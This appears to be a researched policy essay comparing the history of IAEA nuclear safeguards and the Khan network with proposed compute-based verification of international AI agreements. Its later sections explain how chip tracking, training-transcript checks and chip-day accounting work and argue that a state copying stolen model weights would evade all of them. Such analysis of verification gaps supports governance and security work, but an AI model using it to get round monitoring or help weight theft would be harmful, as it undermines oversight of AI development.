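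From that point inspectors could do what safeguards were designed for. By November 2007 the IAEA had watched Iran install 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges, 2,952 in all. It knew that Iran had fed in about 1,240 kg of uranium hexafluoride since February, and its samples showed enrichment of up to 4%. It had made seven unannounced inspections in eight months. Discovering the purchase in 1988 would have meant dealing with three researchers and a box of parts. By 2007 the IAEA was monitoring the plant well, but Iran could build and repair it largely without Khan.

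Outsiders now monitor North Korea's production mainly by satellite. The country began building a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon in December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility*, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, toured the finished building in June 2026. The IAEA thinks the plant could house up to 28 cascades, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a British research group, that all the known sites have a combined capacity of 90,900 separative work units a year. That is more than eleven times what Hecker's hosts claimed in 2010. In autumn 2026 North Korea extended its original plant, finishing the exterior of the extension within about six weeks. The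 IAEA followed the work through satellite images because its inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009, according to AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026).

Inspectors have lost access to most of what they had been monitoring in Iran. Israel and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let the IAEA back into them. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the attacks began. About 625 kg of this was hexafluoride enriched to around 20% or 60%. Even if all of it had been at 20%, it would have contained 125 kg of uranium-235, or five significant quantities. Fighting that began in February 2026 hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards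 inspections*. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing started. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

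## How the nuclear regime was repaired, and what still gets through

Most of the repairs to safeguards came after two scandals. In the first, inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had passed its inspections while running a secret weapons programme. The second was the Khan network. The table compares Iraq with Khan's three known customers, counting from when each first received centrifuge technology.

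| State | What inspectors monitored | What came from abroad | First centrifuge transfer | Years to discovery | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, before 1991 | Research reactors and their fuel at Tuwaitha | Centrifuge drawings, parts and advice from German engineers | About 1988 | About 3 | Inspectors with special powers after the Gulf War, helped by a defector and foreign intelligence |
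| Libya | Reactor fuel at Tajura; uranium ore concentrate | Centrifuges and parts, uranium hexafluoride, bomb plans | 1997 | 3 (the IAEA found out after 6) | American and British intelligence |
| Iran | Research reactor in Tehran; laboratories at Isfahan | P-1 and P-2 drawings, P-1 parts | 1987 | 15 | An exile opposition group, though intelligence services had earlier signs |
| North Korea | Frozen plutonium plants at Yongbyon | About two dozen centrifuges, drawings, advice | About 1997 | About 5 | American intelligence |

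Routine accountancy did not provide the first lead in any of these cases. In Iraq, it correctly confirmed that all the reactor fuel was there. In Libya, nothing about the declared fuel indicated that the country had centrifuges. In Iran, measurements showed that uranium gas was missing, but only after inspectors had learned that the cylinders existed. Measurement was most useful in North Korea, where it contradicted the country's plutonium declaration in 1992. Inspectors then monitored the spent fuel for eight years, but this gave them no information about enrichment.

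Accountancy may still have influenced what these governments tried. Iraq, for example, considered both taking declared fuel and building a secret enrichment plant. Taking declared fuel risked detection within months, so a secret plant could look safer even though it was slower and cost far more.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq accepted comprehensive safeguards in 1972. Inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a large research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the reactor fuel. After Israel bombed one of the reactors in 1981, Iraq began a secret enrichment programme and did some of the early work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The inspectors had the right to visit only the agreed strategic points, which did not include those buildings.

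Iraq's main enrichment method used calutrons, which fire electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The field bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 slightly more sharply, so collectors can catch it separately. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, abandoned them as inefficient and later declassified much of the technology, so Iraqi scientists could learn the basics from a library. German engineers who had worked on URENCO's centrifuges helped Iraq develop its own.

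Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War gave inspectors new powers. Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to disclose its nuclear programme and let the IAEA search for anything Iraq left out. Iraq at first denied having any enrichment programme. In June 1991, inspectors acting on intelligence caught up with a convoy of trucks carrying calutron parts and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the calutron programme within two weeks.

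Four years later Iraq disclosed a plan that would have tested accountancy directly. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all in place. Allied bombing ended the project in January 1991. By the IAEA's estimates, a state would need one to three months to turn irradiated fuel of this kind into weapon parts, so inspections six months apart could easily have come too late.

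### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA's Board began by using powers it already had. In 1992 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections and asked states to report new plants as soon as they decided to build them. A voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear equipment followed in 1993. The agency also began taking environmental samples during its inspections.

Anything beyond this needed the consent of each state. The secretariat called the reforms Programme 93+2 because it began work in 1993 and hoped to finish in two years, though it took four. The IAEA's record of the drafting describes a second discussion draft in March 1996 and a formal text that June, and the Board approved the model agreement in May 1997. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), the agreement was meant to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities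 as well as declared ones.

The protocol gives the IAEA information about equipment, which the older agreements largely ignored. Latvia's version, printed in the official gazette Latvijas Vēstnesis, requires the country to report the identity and quantity of each listed item it exports, where the buyer will use it and when it leaves. Importing countries don't have to report anything unless the IAEA asks them to confirm a delivery. The agency would normally ask because the exporter had already reported the shipment, so it would normally have no reason to ask about an unreported one.

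States must also report certain kinds of manufacturing, including making centrifuge rotor tubes and assembling centrifuges. SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that made stationary aluminium parts for Libya, did neither. Its exports might have counted as listed equipment if the parts were specially designed for centrifuges, but the Malaysian government could have reported them only if it had known what they were.

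The protocol requires states to describe government-backed research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material. This would have covered Iran's early centrifuge work but not weapon design, which isn't part of the fuel cycle.

Inspectors also gain much wider access. They can go anywhere on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and to other places the state has listed, such as uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuge parts. They can also ask to take environmental samples at a specific location elsewhere in the country. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way, such as by letting them take samples at a neighboring location.

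This is an improvement on the old rules, under which Iran could keep inspectors out of the Kalaye workshop for months. But the IAEA has to know which workshop to ask about. The protocol also allows sampling across wide areas, which might pick up traces from a plant nobody has identified. The Board must first approve the method and the arrangements for using it, and it has not done so.

### Why the reforms did not expose Libya or Iran

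Neither Libya nor Iran had the protocol in force while it was buying from the Khan network. Iran signed in December 2003 and Libya in March 2004, after others had exposed them. Iran never ratified the protocol but applied it voluntarily until early 2006. It resumed in January 2016 under the nuclear deal and stopped again in February 2021 on its parliament's orders, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A government hiding a weapons programme has an obvious reason not to sign, and the IAEA cannot force it to.

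Refusing to sign is only part of the explanation, because workshops in Turkey and South Africa also supplied Libya, and both countries brought the protocol into force while the network was still filling Libya's order, Turkey in 2001 and South Africa in 2002. Neither government's declarations exposed the workshops. The governments probably weren't concealing them on purpose. A state can report only what its officials know, and the suppliers hid their business from them too.

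The protocol therefore probably would not have exposed Libya's purchases even if Libya had signed in 1997. Libya would have had to falsify more forms, and it would have run a greater risk of being caught because inspectors could have visited more places and taken swipe samples there. The protocol might have helped sooner in Iran, but again only if somebody had pointed inspectors to Kalaye.

### How many states have accepted it

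At the end of 2024, 137 of the world's 188 states without nuclear weapons (73%) had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. Another 47 had the agreement but no protocol, and four had neither, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*.

The numbers have grown slowly since then. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board in June, divides the states with both agreements into 75 for which the agency has reached its "broader conclusion" and 63 that it is still evaluating, for a total of 138. Guinea and Somalia also brought both agreements into force in 2026, which raises the total to at least 140. The IAEA's figure of 144 protocols for June 2025 is higher because it includes those of the five recognised nuclear-weapon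 states and India, which do not have comprehensive agreements.

The broader conclusion is the IAEA's finding that all of a state's nuclear material, including any undeclared material, has remained in peaceful use. For most other states with a protocol, the agency can vouch only for declared material. In its report on 2024, the IAEA put 61 states in this weaker category and moved Morocco out of it.

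A state that signs an Additional Protocol is not bound by it until it enters into force. Algeria signed in February 2018, but the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* shows no entry into force for Algeria's protocol by the end of 2024.

For some states with very little nuclear material, the Small Quantities Protocol suspends most of the usual safeguards procedures. The Board tightened the protocol's standard text more than 20 years ago, but some states still use the old version, and the European Union notes that the IAEA cannot draw any safeguards conclusion about them. The protocol makes sense for risks that come from uranium and plutonium, but a country with no uranium can still have a machine shop or a free port, which were more useful to the Khan network.

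### Supplier controls

Iraq had bought many of its machine tools and metals openly, because they also had ordinary industrial uses. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a second control list to cover such dual-use goods, including precision machine tools, maraging steel and the frequency changers that drive centrifuge motors. Members also agreed that year to sell reactors and other specifically nuclear items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if those states had comprehensive safeguards.

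The list gives licensing officers a reason to ask who is buying. Members also tell each other when they refuse a licence, so a buyer turned down in Germany should not be able to place the same order in Italy. A series of refusals can show what a country is trying to build before anything ships. The IAEA's material accounts could never provide this information about attempted transfers.

Smugglers can read control lists, though, and buy goods that fall outside them. The 300 tonnes of aluminium that went to SCOPE were not on any control list. Many governments therefore added catch-all controls, and the suppliers added them to their guidelines in 2004. Under a catch-all rule, an exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted product if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that it may be for a nuclear weapons programme.

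Catch-all controls would have applied to suppliers who knew what their goods were for, such as the Tinners. They would have done much less about a metal dealer selling to a car-parts factory in Malaysia. These controls make it harder for a supplier to claim a shipment was legal, but somebody still has to find out what it is for.

The group's members also control only their own exports. Pakistan and North Korea, which supplied the most sensitive technology in several of these cases, have never belonged to it.

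### Stopping ships

In December 2002, Spanish marines boarded an unflagged ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen. The United States let the cargo go because it found no legal basis for seizing it. The following May, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, through which governments agree to help each other intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. More than 100 states have since endorsed its principles.

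The initiative has no treaty, headquarters or inspectors. It gives participants practice in working together and helps them quickly find the right official in another country. Several major shipping registries have also signed agreements with the United States that speed up permission to board their ships. These arrangements don't identify which of the millions of containers at sea holds centrifuge parts. In the BBC China case the CIA supplied that information, and the searchers still missed a container.

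Interception also works only when there is a shipment to stop. It could have stopped the machine tools bound for Libya, but the bomb plans would have fitted in a passenger's hand luggage, and a digital copy could have been sent electronically.

### Laws against private traffickers

The Khan network benefited from countries that hardly regulated its business. The Security Council tried to fix this in April 2004 by unanimously adopting Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every member of the United Nations to prohibit private groups and individuals from acquiring or trafficking in weapons of mass destruction, and to control exports, transshipment and financing. It therefore applies even to countries like Pakistan that have not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

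Several countries where the network had done business later passed export control laws, starting with Pakistan in 2004, followed by the United Arab Emirates in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010. A prosecutor dealing with another company like SCOPE would now at least have a relevant statute. Under the resolution, states also report to a Security Council committee on their laws and how they enforce them.

But the committee cannot inspect a port or punish a state for weak enforcement. A state can accurately report an export law that it has too few customs officers to enforce. The resolution also defines its targets as people acting without the lawful authority of a state. That definition would cover Khan's sales to Libya if he acted on his own, as Pakistan maintains, but it fits sales from one government to another much less well.

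### Procurement records and whole-state evaluation

While investigating the Khan network, IAEA inspectors in Libya and Iran learned to compare purchase records with the equipment on site and with what suppliers said in interviews. In 2004 the agency set up a unit to study covert nuclear trade, and it later asked companies to report suspicious enquiries.

An enquiry can be revealing even if no sale follows. A trading firm with no factory might email a manufacturer to ask for a dozen vacuum pumps that resist corrosion by uranium gas, then lose interest when the manufacturer asks who will use them. One such email proves little, but similar emails to companies in five countries might show the IAEA that someone is equipping an enrichment plant.

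However, companies and governments share this information voluntarily, and the IAEA cannot demand a private firm's order book. A supplier who is complicit in an illicit deal, or who believes the buyer's cover story, will not report it.

The agency now combines trade information with state declarations, inspection results, satellite images, scientific papers and intelligence from member governments. Its analysts evaluate each state as a whole and map the routes by which it could acquire material for a weapon, including secret plants and undeclared imports. They then concentrate inspections on the steps that seem most plausible for that state. In 1983 the agency largely checked each plant's accounts separately. Evaluating the whole state at least lets analysts ask why a country that has declared no centrifuges is buying steel for them.

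Russia and some other states objected in the early 2010s that this gave the agency too much discretion and could let hostile governments influence inspections through the intelligence they supplied. The concern has a basis. In March 2003 the IAEA established that documents the United States had given it about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. But the agency caught the forgery by checking the documents, and refusing all outside intelligence would have left it with little beyond what states chose to declare.

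The analysis is also limited by its purpose, because it covers only the routes to material that a state could use in a weapon. A bomb design may make analysts more worried about a country, but having one is not a step on any of those routes.

### Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

All these repairs existed by September 2007, when Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. The IAEA did not know what the building was. Seven months later, in April 2008, the agency received an allegation that it had been a nuclear reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010). Syria had cleared the site by then.

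American officials presented their evidence publicly on 24 April 2008. They said the reactor had been close to operating and that North Korea had helped build it (Malvisi, 2026, *What the IAEA’s latest findings reveal about Assad’s secret nuclear program*). They also said construction had begun in 2001. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images before they knew its purpose, and photographs from inside helped them identify it as a reactor in 2007.

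Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the particles came from Israeli missiles and did not let the inspectors return. The IAEA never used its power to demand a special inspection. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, a finding the IAEA (2012) later restated. It could not determine the purpose of three other locations. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance.

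The Syrian case stalled until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In July 2026 the new government reported a site containing nuclear material. Inspectors visited it in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. Excavation at Al Kibar had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor. The IAEA also listed an undeclared plant that had made the fuel.

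Measured against the 10-tonne yardstick for natural uranium, Syria's hidden stock was:

73 ÷ 10 = 7.3 significant quantities

Accountancy is supposed to track this kind of material, but Syria never declared it, so nothing appeared to be missing.

The reactor would have been useful for making bombs. The IAEA and American officials compared it to North Korea's gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon. If Syria's had the same thermal power, about 25 megawatts, and ran for 300 days a year, a typical yield of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day would give:

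25 × 300 × 0.9 = 6,750 g, or about 6.8 kg a year

That is slightly less than the 8 kg in a significant quantity. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called this type of reactor very efficient at producing material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026).

None of the repairs revealed the reactor Syria was building at Al Kibar. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force. It did have to report a new reactor as soon as it decided to build one, so it was in violation from the beginning, whereas Iran had been able to start Natanz legally. But the rule didn't help anyone find the reactor. North Korea was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and Resolution 1540 was aimed mainly at private traffickers. Governments could have stopped a shipment through the Proliferation Security Initiative only if they had known about it in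 time.

Al Kibar also suggests that production can be hard to see even after a country moves beyond drawings. Syria built a reactor and made tonnes of fuel for it while the IAEA was inspecting the country's small declared research reactor. An operating reactor would have been easier to spot because it gives off heat and needs a steady flow of cooling water, but Israel destroyed this one before it started. The IAEA's finding that Syria made the fuel itself suggests that North Korea's most valuable contribution may have been the reactor's design and advice on how to build it.

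On 9 September 2026 the Board declared that Syria was no longer in non-compliance, as The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board resolves issues over past Syrian nuclear activities* reports. The uranium will stay in Syria under IAEA oversight. The agency got its answers 19 years after the bombing because a new government had no interest in keeping the old one's secret.

### Information that can be copied

Designs and know-how are the hardest things for any of these measures to control. An IAEA circular describes the suppliers' second set of guidelines as covering software and technology as well as equipment and materials, so emailing a controlled centrifuge drawing abroad can require a licence, just as shipping a machine tool does. The main difficulty is enforcement, because an email doesn't go through customs, where an officer might check for a licence.

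The Additional Protocol does even less about designs. Its export reports cover equipment and certain materials, such as graphite for reactors, so a state can send a complete set of centrifuge drawings abroad without including it in those reports. The recipient should declare a government research project if it starts one, but it has no fuel-cycle research to report if it only stores the drawings.

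Suppliers have had more success by keeping designs out of the deal. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on selling enrichment plants. Its members should now, as far as practicable, avoid handing over the technology for designing and making the machines, and should sell plants on terms that let the buyer run them as a sealed "black box" but not copy them. This can work when the seller wants to keep the designs secret, but it doesn't stop a seller like Khan or the spread of drawings that have already leaked.

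Inspectors in Iraq had extraordinary powers and still did not find every drawing. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's centrifuge programme, buried a barrel of centrifuge documents and sample parts in his Baghdad garden after the 1991 war. Inspectors searched Iraq for most of the 1990s and again from late 2002, but they never found it. Obeidi gave the contents to the Americans in June 2003, after they had occupied the country.

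## What compute-based AI verification would count, and how copied weights escape it

Compute-based verification tracks AI chips and checks their use. It relies on the fact that training a leading model takes many expensive chips, which few companies can make.

A rough calculation shows how many chips are involved. Suppose a training run takes 10^26 operations and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022. The run gets only 40% of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One chip then contributes:

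10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 operations

The whole run needs:

10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

A country would struggle to buy and power 29,000 of these chips without anyone noticing. The trained model is a file, so it is much easier to hide.

### Catching a secret training run

Later designs borrow a good deal from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from 2022. Shavit considers a company or government that would break a rule on training only if it could still appear to comply. The design has three parts:

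- Each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory, which an inspector can retrieve later.
- The chip's owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
- Countries that make chips track each one from the factory, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

An inspector who finds a snapshot on a chip asks which training run it came from, and the owner has to produce a matching transcript. To protect trade secrets, the owner hands over only hashes at first, short fingerprints computed from the files. The two sides then check the transcript by repeating some of the training.

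Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating only parts of it. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and each step depends on the previous weights and a batch of data. Inspectors can start from one saved version of the weights, repeat the next few steps with the declared data and see whether they arrive at roughly the next saved version. A cheater would have to invent a false training history in which each version actually leads to the next. Shavit thinks a good protocol could make this impractical, but treats designing one as an unsolved technical problem.

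Inspectors do not need to look at every chip either. Imagine a country with 500,000 chips that used 29,000 of them for a banned run, and suppose each of those still holds an incriminating snapshot. If inspectors check 50 chips at random, the chance that they miss every guilty one is:

(1 − 29,000 ÷ 500,000)^50 ≈ 0.05

So a sample of 50 chips would catch the run about 95% of the time, because a big training run leaves traces on so many chips. Nuclear accountants have a much lower detection rate in a large plutonium plant.

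Shavit writes that if inspectors fail to prevent a banned training run, anyone can then copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer graphics cards, since running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it. Shavit calls the spread of dangerous trained models a major challenge but leaves it out of scope. Policing it through hardware would mean monitoring what people do on their own computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable. The design therefore focuses on how dangerous models are created.

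Shavit also cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as evidence that verification of this kind can work. The treaty is a reasonable precedent for checking how a country uses the centrifuges it has declared, but a weaker one for detecting centrifuges it bought from Khan.

### Accounting for chip-hours

Inspectors first have to know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart describe two methods. In the simpler one, inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. In the more technical one, servers in known places measure how quickly a chip replies, which limits how far away it can be. A signal cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Each chip signs its replies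 with a secret key, but anyone who extracts the key can make another device pose as that chip.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. A cheat could train a model in several ordinary-looking buildings instead of one enormous data centre.

Once inspectors know how many chips there are, they can keep accounts of what the chips do. Each data centre keeps a register of its work and inspectors verify as much of it as they can. What remains is a subtraction, as it was for plutonium:

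unverified chip-days = (chips × days) − chip-days of verified work

For example, a state with 50,000 declared chips has 5 million chip-days available over 100 days. If inspectors verify 4 million of them, 1 million remain unverified. The run calculated above needs 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 2.9 million chip-days, so the state cannot have completed it in that time. Most of these designs are ultimately meant to show that too few chip-days are left over for a violation.

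However, inspectors would have to add up unverified chip-days across periods, because a state that secretly used 1 million in each period would finish the run in 290 days.

The argument also depends on how large a dangerous training run is. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less compute. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators set their threshold at 10^25, because one of 10^26 could miss some capable models. McCandlish said the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so their models may take more compute.

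A run of 10^26 operations is therefore on the large side for a Claude model, though the largest ones may have used more. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. A run of 10^25 operations would take only 290,000 chip-days, so the state in the example could have completed three such runs in the chip time that inspectors left unverified. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 94% of the chips' time.

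Some people in the industry are looking for a measure that does not depend on counting operations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but argued that the measure has drawbacks as a basis for limits. One weakness is that it does not reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. A loss limit would cope with gains in efficiency better than a limit on operations would, but as proposed it is a promise by each company about the models it develops.

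### What the designs say about inference

Inspectors could in principle monitor inference as well as training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes how a model is used at inference time, and with how much compute, among the claims that verification might cover. In practice, inspectors are often supposed to leave inference alone, because it is how ordinary users benefit from AI.

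One of Scher and Thiergart's more promising ideas is for an inspector to let 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict their connection to the outside. The chips could still produce text, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run, which requires much more communication. During training, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of corrections is about a terabyte at one byte per weight. A model answering questions sends out only text, and ten billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, come to about 40 gigabytes. The restriction seems a sensible way to separate training from answering questions, but a stolen model would run under it just as well as a legitimate one.

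Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that monitoring inference is hard because inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. They also include protection against theft among the work that has to start early. This is good advice, but if the security fails, inspectors have no obvious way to detect the failure through chip accounting.

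Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, come closest to the nuclear distinction between correctness and completeness. Inspectors would check that declared uses of compute are what the state says they are, and that the resulting models have the required properties. They would also check that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has hidden chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues propose six fairly independent ways of doing this:

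- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The technical methods in Baker and colleagues' design need much more research, while whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon. The design covers both training and deployment, but only when they use thousands of AI chips for several months. It deliberately excludes smaller activities to limit intrusion. Baker and colleagues discuss theft mainly as something inspections might cause, so they focus much of their work on checking models without exposing them.

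A stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would:

- ban training runs above 10^24 operations
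- approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations
- prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips in one place outside monitored facilities
- restrict research that would make training more efficient

Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, are a sensible limit on training. At the speed assumed above, they would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations:

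10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.56 × 10^8 seconds

The research restrictions exist because this protection weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in three years.

Scher and colleagues' agreement would let people keep using existing models. They argue that the world has to stop new training before anyone produces a system that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. After that, they say, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. They are right about the timing, because weights can be copied and a ban on new training helps most before a dangerous model exists.

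Some capable models can no longer be recalled because their developers have published the weights. Scher and colleagues cite two near-frontier models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, and estimate that training each took four or five times as many operations as the ban they propose would allow. Under the agreement nobody could train such a model again, but anyone who had downloaded the weights would still have them.

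In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They move almost all their chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which each side's auditors can inspect. Other auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go there too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under control.

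That is an impressive percentage, but the remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of chips. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, it would be 15,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over six months. Keeping the hidden share small also wouldn't limit which models those chips could run.

Critics have mostly attacked other parts of the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the agreement. Friedman adds that both sides would have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and that by Plan A's own assessment many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Plan A would also publish advances in algorithms, on the assumption that every cluster big enough to exploit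 them would be monitored. After Anthropic's announcement, backslashN questioned that assumption, since smaller unmonitored clusters would become dangerous sooner if leading models need less compute than the plan's writers thought. One reply concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan assumed, so the pause could not last as long. Another said that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which may still be a lot.

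These are good objections, but they concern secret training. Even if inspectors detected every training run in the world, a state could still get a model from someone else.

### Copying a model instead of training one

Suppose that a leading model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte. The file is one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Like many large models, this one uses only some of its weights for each token, say 100 billion. Each of those takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Generating 10 billion tokens then takes:

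2 × 10^11 × 10^10 = 2 × 10^21 operations

Compared with the training run, that is:

10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^21) = 50,000 times less

If the run had taken 10^25 operations, the ratio would still be 5,000.

The state also needs enough memory to hold the model. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which is enough for the weights with some room to spare. Chips usually work less efficiently when running a model than when training one, but even at 10% of their full speed, 16 chips would generate the 10 billion tokens in about two weeks. The 2025 draft lets people keep 16 chips outside monitored facilities. That limit would hold up a banned training run for five years but would barely slow down a copied model.

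Now suppose the state with 50,000 declared chips obtains a copy of the model. The table shows what each check would find in this case and what it would find if the state had instead trained the model secretly.

| Check | State that trains the model | State that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips from the factory | Must obtain 29,000 chips secretly or misuse declared ones | Needs no undeclared chips |
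| Re-running declared training | Must forge a transcript or leave the run out | Declares all its real training, and the re-runs match |
| Adding up chip-days | Must hide 2.9 million | Needs about 230 |
| Searching for hidden data centres | Needs about 20 megawatts for the chips alone | Needs about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home car charger |

The copying state passes all four checks with correct and complete declarations about its training. Libya was in a similar position in 2002, when all its reactor fuel was at Tajura and its centrifuge parts were elsewhere. The 230 chip-days are less than 0.005% of the state's total, so even if the state used declared chips, they would fall within the ordinary uncertainty of the accounts.

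The main premise comes from Shavit: copying weights is undetectable, and a copy can run on ordinary hardware. The rest is an inference from the arithmetic and from what each design checks. By this reasoning, the state would pass the checks on training, though a whistleblower, for instance, could still expose it.

Shavit's snapshots might also catch a state that ran the copied model on a monitored chip, because the chip could save weights for which the state had no training transcript. The state could avoid this by using chips outside the system. Shavit points out that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features. The state could also use consumer cards, although it would need about 42 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each to hold a model this size.

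Running the model on a large scale would be harder to hide. An AI agent that continuously produces 50 tokens a second generates about 1.6 billion a year, so 10 billion tokens is a year's work for about six agents. To use 10^26 operations on inference, the state would have to run more than 300,000 agents for a year. That would take a large data centre, and inspectors might reasonably ask what the state was using it for.

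So the gap matters most for tasks that a few copies of a model could do. Six agents could not replace a country's office workers, but they might find serious flaws in widely used software if the model is good at that. Verifiers who count chips would probably notice a state using a stolen model across its economy long before they noticed a small team using one for cyberattacks.

### How well companies protect their weights

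None of this matters much if nobody can steal the weights. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale in 2024 for judging how well a developer protects them. It has five security levels:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and some insiders |
| 4 | Most operations by capable states |
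| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below level 3, according to one account of the report (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Another account puts both companies below level 3 (Mehta, 2026: *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The difference matters little here, because level 3 is not meant to stop a determined state.

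Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies, said their security was well below what they would need against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match their warnings about the risks of AI, and that the government should require them to do more.

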